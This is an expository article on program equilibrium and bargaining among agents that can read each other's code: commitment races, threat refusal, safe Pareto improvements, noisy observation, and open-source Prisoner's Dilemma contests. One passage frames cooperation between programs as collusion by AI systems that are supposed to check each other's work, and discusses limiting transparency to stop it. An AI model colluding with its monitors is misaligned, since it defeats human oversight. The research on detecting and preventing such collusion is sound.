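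Under this rule, the two sides lose little when their demands overlap slightly, but their losses grow quickly as the overlap grows. If each side demands 60% and uses the same rule to defend it, each gets 20%. The rule helps only if the two sides' ideas of a fair share are already close.

Within days, the post's author found a problem that might be fatal. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and yield to opponents that have made themselves immovable and issued an ultimatum, provided they became immovable without knowing that the agent would yield. The exception seems harmless because it doesn't encourage anyone who knows about it, but if many agents add it, becoming immovable benefits anyone who does so in ignorance, and the race to commit resumes. A commenter answers that refusing still punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, but this works only if whoever made that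 decision took the refusal into account. The author also came to doubt that an agent can think about bargaining without accidentally imagining the other side in enough detail to be influenced by it.

### A waiting period

*Boomerang*, another forum proposal, would change the way agents make commitments. Agents would register them with a shared institution or computer network, and each commitment would become binding only after a fixed waiting period. The rules are roughly as follows:

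- The owner may withdraw a commitment during the waiting period.
- The owner submits the decision to keep or withdraw it in sealed form, and reveals it only after the period ends.
- Only the later of two committers may make this decision depend on what the other decides.

Suppose Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before he learns of her commitment. They would crash without the protocol, but it lets Bob submit the sealed instruction "withdraw if Alice doesn't". Alice keeps her commitment, Bob swerves, and they get 3 and 1 instead of 0 each.

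A commenter on *Boomerang* objects that a player who expects to be first would rather commit irrevocably elsewhere. Defenders reply that the first player loses nothing by using the protocol, because their commitment becomes final before the other's. But players who are slow to register would still have a reason to commit elsewhere, and the proposal's author concedes that keeping everyone on the same system would take an enormous amount of cooperation. The protocol prevents the crash caused by delayed news, but players still have a reason to hurry, since whoever registers first gets 3.

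### Refusing threats

An agent known to give in to threats invites them. Suppose a threatener demands 4 and, if refused, can make the victim lose 10 while losing 1 itself. If the victim gives in with probability *y*, a threat that the threatener is committed to carrying out earns it 4*y* − (1 − *y*) on average, which is positive whenever *y* is above 1/5. If the threatener can see that the victim never gives in, it has no reason to make the threat.

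The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this case in 1984, imagining people who are transparent to each other. Someone known to carry out every threat could enslave the others, who could protect themselves by becoming known to ignore threats. This protection fails in Parfit's example of two people on an island, one of whom forgets that the other now ignores threats. He threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut, the other refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut.

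A policy of refusing threats protects an agent only if the threatener learns of it before committing to the threat. Otherwise the agent loses 10 instead of the 4 it would have lost by giving in. Agents may therefore race to commit to refusing threats, just as they race to commit to making them.

A program that ignores threats also needs a definition of a threat. Parfit says that "I shall do X unless you do Y" is a warning if X would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if X would be worse for both of us. By this test, a program that defects against defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma is giving a warning, because defecting is better for its own player. A program in Chicken that crashes into anyone who won't swerve is making a threat, so an agent that ignored all threats would ignore it, even if the program's purpose is to protect the outcome in which each player gets 2.

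The pie example is harder. If Bob destroys the pie rather than accept 4 slices, he loses 4 and Alice loses 8, so his refusal counts as a threat. Bob would reply that he was due 6 slices, and that Alice was threatening him by insisting on 8. Whether an action makes someone worse off depends on the baseline, and to choose one, Alice and Bob would have to agree on what is fair, which is what they were fighting over.

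### Making conflict less costly

Some researchers try to reduce the harm when demands clash, rather than resolve the dispute over demands. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the players approach a game so that each does at least as well as they would have in the original game, however that game would have turned out. The players don't need to know how likely a conflict is or agree on a fair division.

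A surrogate goal is one example. Suppose the threatener above threatens to burn down a house, and the owner's agent gives in 70% of the time. The owner changes the agent so that it minds losing a worthless clay pot as much as losing the house. Smashing the pot lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.9, while burning the house lowers it by 1. The threatener therefore threatens the pot instead, and the agent still gives in 70% of the time.

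| | Threat against the house | Threat against the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's average loss | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Threatener's average gain | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.53 |

Both sides do better, and the demand stays the same. The threatener must be able to check that the agent will respond to a threat against the pot just as it would to one against the house, and readable code can make that possible.

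*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the general theory. In its main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert and send representatives to handle the dispute. Each representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Bringing an army is better whatever the other side does, so by default both bring one. If both demand the desert, they go to war.

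The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of demands as if it were a war.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs by default | Payoffs the representatives are told to pursue | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

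The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference for the countries is that war becomes a harmless disagreement. This reasoning assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't affect their play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert one time in four, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries benefit even if they have no idea how often their representatives will clash.

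Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because otherwise a country could gain by sending an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs that read each other can implement such safe Pareto improvements as program equilibria. They also prove that, under their assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

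People who make their own decisions cannot easily prove that they will treat a harmless clash as a war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore use commitments that others can check afterward. In their example, two countries in a dispute over a seaway write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. They have agreed in advance which real outcome or lottery over outcomes will follow from each pair of moves. A country that would have won the dispute still gets 5, while the loser gets 2 instead of 0. If both choose diplomacy, each gets 3.2 instead of 2. If both choose force, they face a lottery between diplomacy and war instead of certain war. The countries still have to carry out the result, but everyone can see whether they do.

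### Would each player agree to it?

A player might still turn down a safe Pareto improvement for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this worry with renegotiation programs, which work roughly like this:

```
if the opponent is not a renegotiation program:
    play the default program
otherwise:
    work out what the two default programs would do
    if both sides propose the same improvement on that outcome:
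        carry it out
    otherwise:
        do what the default program would have done
```

In the meeting example, two inflexible defaults would choose different slots, and each person would get 0. If both programs propose slot 3 as the improvement, each person gets 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by turning their default program into a renegotiation program, if they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. This means they are certain that any opponent that doesn't renegotiate with the new program will treat it exactly as it would have treated the default.

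The players may still propose different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. Each player then has no reason to leave out a fallback that gives them the least they would get in any outcome that is efficient in this sense. They call the pair of these minimum payoffs the Pareto meet minimum.

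In Chicken, the guaranteed minimum is 1 for each driver, the payoff for swerving while the other goes straight. In the pie example, it is 6 slices for Alice but 0 for Bob, because an efficient division can give Alice everything. The guarantee therefore protects players only from doing worse than if they had given in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that in games with partly conflicting interests, some beliefs always leave the players with no more than this minimum.

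This second result requires players to be certain that opponents won't respond to the added fallback by bargaining harder. The reasoning is that the fallback gives an opponent no more than complete surrender would, so the opponent would gain little by provoking a conflict to get it. The proofs also assume that players choose their programs independently and can verify exactly how the other player's program would have responded to different programs.

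Chicken shows why the assumption about harder bargaining matters. If a crash leads to the fallback of 1 each, always going straight earns *r* + 3(1 − *r*) on average, while waiting still earns *r* + 2(1 − *r*). Going straight is better unless the other side is certain to go straight too. Because the fallback makes a crash less harmful, it gives authors more reason to risk one, and two who would otherwise have waited and averaged 2 may both go straight and get 1.

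The Center on Long-Term Risk compares two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the scheme. A program that always goes straight meets this condition, even if its author chose it only because of the fallback. Foreknowledge independence also requires the agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An author who would have waited without the fallback fails this second condition. The agenda leaves open whether players need the stricter condition.

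The agenda also questions the belief assumptions. An agent might bargain harder with any opponent that uses safe Pareto improvements, regardless of the details of that opponent's program. The agenda adds that the 2025 paper's algorithm offers its fallback too freely, and suggests offering it only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of it.

The Center plans to test whether current AI models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, study when agents would choose such improvements, and prepare to hand some of that research to AI systems. An early commitment could rule out these improvements altogether. For example, a rule that forbids an AI from ever changing its goals without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human could be reached. Surrogate goals may also work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining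 commitments. An agent that sets its demands first and adopts a surrogate goal afterward may demand more, because it knows that a clash will harm it less.

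## What changes when reading is imperfect?

Under full transparency, a program never misreads its opponent. Real agents will more often have only partial evidence about each other and will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some advantages of being readable shrink gradually as errors become more common, while others can disappear with the first error.

### Translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier called people translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. On his account, whether conditional cooperation benefits a person therefore depends on how well people judge each other.

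Suppose a share *r* of a population are conditional cooperators, the rest always defect, and people meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other with probability *p* and cooperate; otherwise both defect. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector is taken in with probability *q* and gets −1, while the defector gets 3. The average payoffs are:

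- conditional cooperator: 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*;
- defector: 3*rq*.

Conditional cooperation therefore pays better if

*p*/*q* > 3/2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

| Share of conditional cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 1.56 |

The fewer conditional cooperators there are, the better they have to be at telling each other from defectors. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, conditional cooperators do better than defectors only when they make up more than a quarter of the population. If successful types spread, conditional cooperators take over when they start above that share and die out when they start below it.

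By this condition, nearly perfect judgement is almost as good as perfect judgement. With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.01, conditional cooperators do better once they make up more than about 0.5% of the population. Under full transparency, *q* is 0 and any share is enough.

The condition leaves out encounters in which only one of two conditional cooperators recognises the other. In this game, these encounters don't change the average payoff. If each recognises the other independently with probability *p*, each gains an average of 3*p* from the other's cooperation and loses *p* by its own, for a net gain of 2*p*, as before.

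### Checking takes effort

Gauthier's condition treats *p* and *q* as fixed, but people can look more or less carefully. In a 1987 model by the economist Robert Frank, honest people must make an effort to tell other honest people from cheats. Heller and Mohlin cite this model, along with Schelling, for the idea that unselfish preferences can work as commitments because other people respond to them.

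Suppose the effort of checking whether a partner is a defector lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.25. The check is always accurate, and a cooperator who skips it cooperates blindly. If a fraction *r* of the population cooperates, then with the payoffs used here a blind cooperator averages 2*r* − (1 − *r*), or 3*r* − 1. A cooperator who checks can defect against defectors, and averages 2*r* − 0.25. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when cooperators make up less than 75% of the population.

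When *r*, the cooperators' share of the population, is above 75%, nobody checks. Defectors then average 3*r*, which is more than cooperators get, so defectors spread. Below 75%, every cooperator checks and defectors get 0, so cooperators spread if they start with more than 12.5% of the population. The population settles at 75% cooperators, who check four times in nine, and both types average 1.25.

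If checking reduces a cooperator's payoff by *c* instead of 0.25, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − *c*. A smaller *c* brings the population closer to full cooperation, but some defectors survive as long as *c* is above zero, because cooperators stop checking once defectors are rare.

### Commitments seen through noise

Small errors can do much more damage to a simple commitment. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studies a leader who chooses first and a follower who sees the choice imperfectly. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, which can represent two firms in one market. The leader chooses the row.

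| | Cut back | Usual output |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Usual output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from its usual output than from expanding, whatever the follower does. So if the firms choose at the same time, both keep to their usual output and get 4 each. If the follower sees the leader's choice exactly, the leader expands, the follower does best to cut back, and the leader gets 5.

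Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. Bagwell's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the leader is certain to expand.
2. The follower knows this, so it cuts back whatever the report. It treats a report of usual output as an error.
3. The leader can then keep to its usual output without changing the follower's response, and gets 6 instead of 5. Expanding was therefore not an equilibrium.
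4. If the leader is certain to keep to its usual output, the follower again ignores the report and does the same. Neither gains by switching.

If the players don't randomise, the only equilibrium is the one in which the leader gains nothing by going first. This holds for any nonzero chance of error, however small.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. In another equilibrium of this game, the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower always cuts back after a report of expansion, and 49% of the time after a report of usual output. A report of usual output is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is indifferent about how to respond. The leader averages 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists as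 long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. At 75%, the leader still averages 4.5.

In a third equilibrium, the leader expands only 1% of the time. Researchers disagree about which equilibrium players would reach. In *Loss of Commitment*, Schlag and Oechsler compared several models of learning and evolution in Bagwell's example. Only one model always led to the outcome near full commitment, and in typical cases the leader lost its advantage in the long run.

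People did better than most of these models. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for money over five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1% errors, 13 of 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. In another session with 10% errors, this time over ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders expanded in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly believed the reports. After a report of expansion, they kept to their usual output in only 16 of 212 cases. Because followers didn't reason as Bagwell's follower does, expanding worked, and leaders learned that it did.

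Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain that Bagwell's follower learns nothing from a report because they are already certain of the leader's choice. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that the leader's advantage also disappears when observation is accurate but takes a little effort, because a follower who is already certain won't make the effort. In Frank's population, by contrast, checking stays worthwhile because some defectors remain. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that followers are hardly ever completely certain in practice, because they may be unsure of a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

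The kind of imperfection also matters. Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice exactly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. A leader who is expected to expand but keeps to its usual output gets 4 if the follower sees this and 6 if not. Expanding gives a certain 5, so it is an equilibrium if the follower sees the choice at least half the time. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, the follower must see it at least three times in four. A reader who sometimes sees the exact code can therefore support a commitment that a reader with a slightly unreliable report of the code cannot, at least without randomising.

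Bagwell's result also requires a finite set of possible choices and reports, with every report possible after every choice. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) shows that a leader can keep its advantage under noise when firms may produce any quantity. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) finds that with several leaders and followers, small noise always leaves players close to at least one of the outcomes possible with perfect observation, except in games with coincidental ties.

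### Why programs can withstand errors

Suppose two CliqueBots compare their texts, but each comparison independently gives the wrong result with probability ε. Each program then cooperates with probability 1 − ε and averages 2(1 − ε). If one author switches to any other program, the opponent cooperates only when its comparison fails, so the author does best by defecting, which averages 3ε. The two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 0.4. With 1% errors, each gets 1.98 on average, and an author who switched would get at most 0.03.

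A CliqueBot rewritten to ignore failed matches has a different text, and the other CliqueBot would usually notice the difference and defect. This gives each author a reason to keep the original program, even though Bagwell's argument seems to favor the rewrite. Each author may be certain that the opponent is CliqueBot, in which case a failed match must be an error and the author would like the program to ignore it.

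In Bagwell's game, the leader gets no evidence about how the follower will use the report, so the follower can ignore it without affecting the leader's choice. In a program game, an author also commits to how the program responds to evidence, and the other side gets evidence about that too.

Gauthier's condition also gives the limit of 0.4 in a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, with *p* = 1 − ε and *q* = ε. Cooperation remains possible with small errors because a switch still changes how the opponent is likely to respond. The theorem about undetectable deviations applies only when a switch doesn't change the opponent's evidence at all.

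### Cooperating with similar programs

A program may need very little evidence about the other program to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies games in which each program sees only a number measuring how different the two programs are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the programs might be able to see that they come from the same code base.

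In the main example, each program has a threshold and receives a number equal to the difference between the two programs' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. A program cooperates if its number is no higher than its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the difference is 0, so neither number exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

Suppose one author lowers the threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often, which makes the true difference 0.1. This author's program now cooperates 80% of the time, because it cooperates only when the error is at most 0.8, while the opponent cooperates 90% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the author gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because the opponent also cooperates less, so the author's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.9. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since it only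 makes the opponent less cooperative.

The errors can be larger or smaller, as long as the thresholds change to match. But lower thresholds are also equilibria if both programs use the same one. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, each program cooperates 60% of the time and both players average 1.2. The shape of the errors also matters. If cooperation gives the other player 2 instead of 3, and the errors follow a bell curve, programs of this kind cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

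Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any combination of strategies that gives each player at least their minmax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, and that measure needs only two values, 0 and 1. Seeing one number can therefore support as many outcomes as reading the complete code, if somebody chooses the right measure for each outcome.

A natural measure of how much the programs differ would treat the players alike, be lowest for exact copies, and reveal little about programs that are very different. Such a measure allows fewer outcomes. In symmetric games like this Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, an equilibrium must then give both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. This rules out the split of 2.6 and 0.2 that players can enforce under full transparency, so having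 less information can make it easier to settle on a fair outcome.

Finding such an equilibrium by trial and error is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection −5. When the networks took turns learning the best reply to each other, they generally ended up defecting. In other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random networks, and it learned to cooperate at low differences and defect at high ones. Of 28 such pairs, 26 then settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

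### When preferences and deception evolve

Gauthier's population contains only two types, while a 2007 model by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allows every possible preference. Tu and Juang (2018) describe and extend it in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*. In the 2007 model, people choose what they prefer, but a preference spreads according to the payoffs it brings in the base game, whether or not its owner cares about them. Each person sees a partner's preferences with a fixed probability and otherwise knows only how common each preference is.

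If people always see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, which in a symmetric game means that no other strategy would give people more if they all used it. Newcomers can upset an inefficient population by using a "secret handshake". They treat everyone else as the others do, but recognise each other and do better among themselves. For outcomes without randomising, the result still holds when people almost always see each other's preferences, so full transparency is a good guide to that case. With separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, the result is weaker, and an outcome may survive even though another would help one side without hurting the other.

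When preferences are never visible, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the base game. The same holds for outcomes without randomising when people see preferences very rarely. But even a very small chance of recognition can make a difference. Suppose everyone defects except newcomers, who each cooperate only when they recognise another newcomer, which they do 1% of the time. The newcomers average 0.02 against each other, while everyone else gets 0.

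Tu and Juang give an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable at any positive chance of recognition. When that chance is close to zero, mutual cooperation isn't stable either, because it isn't an equilibrium of the base game. They also mention Pardo's result that equilibria such as mutual defection become stable again when misidentification is frequent enough.

These models take people's ability to see preferences as given. Heller and Mohlin instead let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. The cognitive skill this requires lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount. When neither player is deceived, each sees the other's preferences. Except in games with coincidental ties, only efficient outcomes can be stable, even if deception is easy.

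Whether an efficient outcome is stable depends on the effective cost of deception. This is the cost of a higher level of skill divided by that level's chance of deceiving an opponent with the lowest skill, calculated for the level that gives the smallest result. If players can punish each other with a payoff below the efficient one, the efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

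In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose only one higher level of skill is available.

| Cost of the skill | Chance of deceiving | Effective cost | Is mutual cooperation stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.5 | No |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.5 | No |

In the last row, deception almost always fails, but it takes so little effort that it still destabilises cooperation. Only efficient outcomes can be stable, so the population has no stable state. A low success rate for deception is therefore not enough to make a population behave as if it were fully transparent. Deception must also take enough effort that its rare successes aren't worth it.

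### Eight programs under partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues tested how cooperation changes as programs learn more about each other. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as here and a library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate the opponent.

- TitForTatBot does what the opponent would do against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot.
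- OBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against programs that would cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the others if they would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

With full transparency, they found 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points of the set of equilibria. Mixing strategies within a group of these equilibria gives all the others.

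| Group | Extreme equilibria | Programs used | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least one ninth. If the players mix only CooperateBot and DupocBot, that probability must be at least one third, because otherwise DefectBot would get an average payoff above 2.

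Duclaux and colleagues also simulated 1,000 populations that started with random shares of the eight programs. In each population, programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and DupocBot survived in every one.

For partial transparency, each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs instead of the opponent's code. Programs similar to the real opponent get higher probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues measured similarity in two ways:

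- by behaviour, counting how many of the eight programs the two would treat differently;
- by code, counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one.

The transparency level is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that the evidence removes, from 0 to 1. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Evidence that always leaves two equally likely candidates leaves 1 bit, so its transparency level is 2/3. If *H* bits remain on average, the level is 1 − *H*/3.

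Each program also has a caution level, α. It identifies the candidates it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if their probabilities add up to at least α. The next table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Similarity by behaviour | Similarity by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
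| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. With a caution of 0.8 and similarity measured by behaviour, both players defect in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except at a few low levels of transparency, where they keep cycling. The change is abrupt because a program switches its action as soon as the probability of facing a suitable partner reaches its caution level, even though the evidence improves gradually.

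Programs with a caution of 1 cooperate only under full transparency, so their behavior in the fully transparent game doesn't predict their behavior in a nearly transparent one. Programs with a caution of 0.5 cooperate on quite weak evidence.

### How general are the thresholds?

The thresholds depend on how the programs use their evidence. The real opponent is always more similar to itself than to any other program in the library, so it gets the highest probability at every level above 0. A program that responded to the most likely candidate would identify its opponent correctly every time and could act as if it had read the code. The sharp jump at 0.48 comes from the caution rule, not from a lack of information about the opponent.

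The library matters less in the tests that Duclaux and colleagues ran. They repeated the fully transparent analysis with seven, ten and twelve programs and found the same three levels of cooperation. All the simulated populations again reached full cooperation with seven and twelve programs, and 97.5% did with ten. The ten-program library includes a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage over DupocBot.

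None of these libraries includes PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot. If its proof searches succeeded, PrudentBot would average a payoff of 2⅔ against a mixture of two thirds CooperateBot and one third DupocBot, so the mixture would no longer be an equilibrium. Two copies of DupocBot would still be an equilibrium, because no program can exploit DupocBot.

The results also depend on the open question in logic described earlier, which determines the outcomes of DupocBot against DBot and EBot. The main analysis assumes that the necessary proofs are too long to find. If they are short enough, DupocBot and each of these programs cooperate. The fully transparent game then has five groups of equilibria instead of three, and 95.9% of simulated populations reach full cooperation. Under partial transparency, cooperation still appears when transparency is high, but there is no longer a single threshold.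 Cautious programs can also cooperate at some low levels of transparency, stop as transparency rises, and start again when it is higher still.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in the thresholds because mutual cooperation in their experiments represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. Someone who wants to prevent this collusion would try to limit the systems' information about each other. Under the alternative assumption about proofs, however, reducing transparency could sometimes make collusion possible again.

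## What happened when people and language models played?

Duclaux and colleagues chose the library of programs for their 2026 experiments, but entrants in three hobbyist contests wrote their own programs to play versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two of the contests took place in 2013 and 2014 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. The third, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, was on Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions.

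| Contest | What a program could use | Rounds per match | Programs that competed | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2013 | The opponent's code | 1 | 21 | Choose at random, mostly defecting |
| LessWrong, 2014 | Simulations of the opponent, past moves | 100 | 11 | Cooperate if the opponent would punish defection |
| Manifold | The opponent's code, simulations, past moves | 1 to 100 | 42 | Play tit for tat if the opponent would punish defection |

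### Random programs win

Alex Mennen, who ran the 2013 contest, asked each entrant for one program in the programming language Scheme. Each program received its opponent's code and had ten seconds to choose. A program that ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included an example program that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with a particular CooperateBot.

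Margaret Sy won the tournament with 39 points from 20 matches, according to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, and the next two entrants got 38 and 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random whether to cooperate or defect. Sy's defected about 80% of the time. Random programs had an advantage over programs that simulated them, because the simulation and the real match used different random draws. A random program could cooperate in the simulation, which led the simulating program to cooperate, and then defect in the real match.

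Luck also affected the ranking. Three entrants' CooperateBots behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. When a forum member reran the contest 100 times, Sy's program averaged 35.0 points and came third.

An entrant called Quinn submitted the program with the best average, 37.1. It cooperated with the CooperateBots and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. An opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. Quinn's program got 1 either way, so the delay didn't raise its own score, but it could lower a rival's, which helps in a contest that rewards only the highest rank.

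The second-best program on average was a conditional cooperator. It checked that its opponent responded sensibly to being simulated, then copied what the opponent would do. Its author expected many similar entries and a lot of mutual cooperation, but the program defected in every match of the official contest.

Several things made cooperation harder than in the theory. The rules forbade entrants to copy each other's code, so a CliqueBot would have had no partner. A program like DupocBot would have needed a theorem prover that could reason about the opponent's theorem prover. Many entrants barely knew Scheme, and one program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other programs. The contest shows that readable code doesn't produce cooperation when entrants can't write programs that use it well. Nobody could revise a program after seeing the others, so the contest doesn't test whether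 cooperation would be stable.

### Simulating the opponent's future moves

The 2014 contest hid the source code but let each program run its opponent from any history of moves. In each round, two cooperators scored 3 each, two defectors scored 1 each, and a lone defector scored 5 while the cooperator scored 0. After all the programs played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until one program won or several tied. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times.

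In an ordinary game with a known last round, cooperation unravels from the end. Defecting in round 100 is safe because no later round remains for punishment, which makes defecting in round 99 safe too, and so on. A program that can simulate its opponent can punish these defections before they happen. One entrant gave this example:

```
if either side has ever defected:
    defect
if this is round 98, and a simulation shows that
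    the opponent will defect in round 99 or 100:
    defect
otherwise:
    cooperate
```

An opponent that defects in round 98 gains 2 points in that round but loses 2 in each remaining round, so it finishes at least 2 points behind. If the opponent plans to defect after round 98, the program defects in round 98 and never cooperates again. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating in every round, which earns it 300 points.

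The three most successful entries all simulated later rounds to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. Two of them, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, tied for first place, sharing the win in 968 of the 1,000 runs. The third, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, also shared the win in 963 of those runs.

A program called TatForTit won the other 32 runs by defecting near the end. In its match with CheeseBot, it defected in round 98 and won 298 to 293. Both programs would have got 300 by cooperating, so TatForTit gave up 2 points to make CheeseBot lose 7, which was enough to eliminate CheeseBot. A player trying only to maximize its own points would have had no reason to defect.

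Manifold's contest limited programs to 240 characters of JavaScript. In each round, two programs got 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. Each program played every program, including itself, and the organiser averaged the points over the rounds of each match. Of 62 submissions, 42 passed the checks for errors and rule-breaking.

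The winning program, by a user called Multicore, scored 85.5. It was the only one to beat 84, the score every program would have had if all had always cooperated. The next two scored 80.0 and 76.7. Tit for tat came tenth with 66.2, DefectBot got 57.0, and a CooperateBot came last with 42.3.

Multicore's program simulated its opponent's current move and the two moves the opponent would make next if the program defected twice in a row. If the opponent would cooperate on the current move and defect on the next two, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. Like PrudentBot, it took advantage of unconditional cooperators and cooperated with opponents that punish defection. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it showed the simulated opponent the code of tit for tat instead of its own.

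The two later contests show that short programs can find out by simulation whether an opponent responds to defection, and that doing so works well against a mixed field. They provide less evidence about cooperation in a single round, because tit for tat can sustain cooperation in long enough matches without access to the opponent's code.

### Clues, supporters and traps

Many authors wrote programs that searched an opponent's code for simple clues instead of working out what the opponent would do. The program that came last in 2013 cooperated with one defector because the defector's code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, because DefectBot's code contains none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread".

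Three of the public entries on Manifold used clues of this kind:

| When the program cooperated | Score |
|---|---|
| The opponent was a copy, or its code lacked the word "Math", which JavaScript uses to draw random numbers | 48.0 |
| The opponent's code had more than 15 characters | 50.1 |
| The opponent's code contained "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate | 55.0 |

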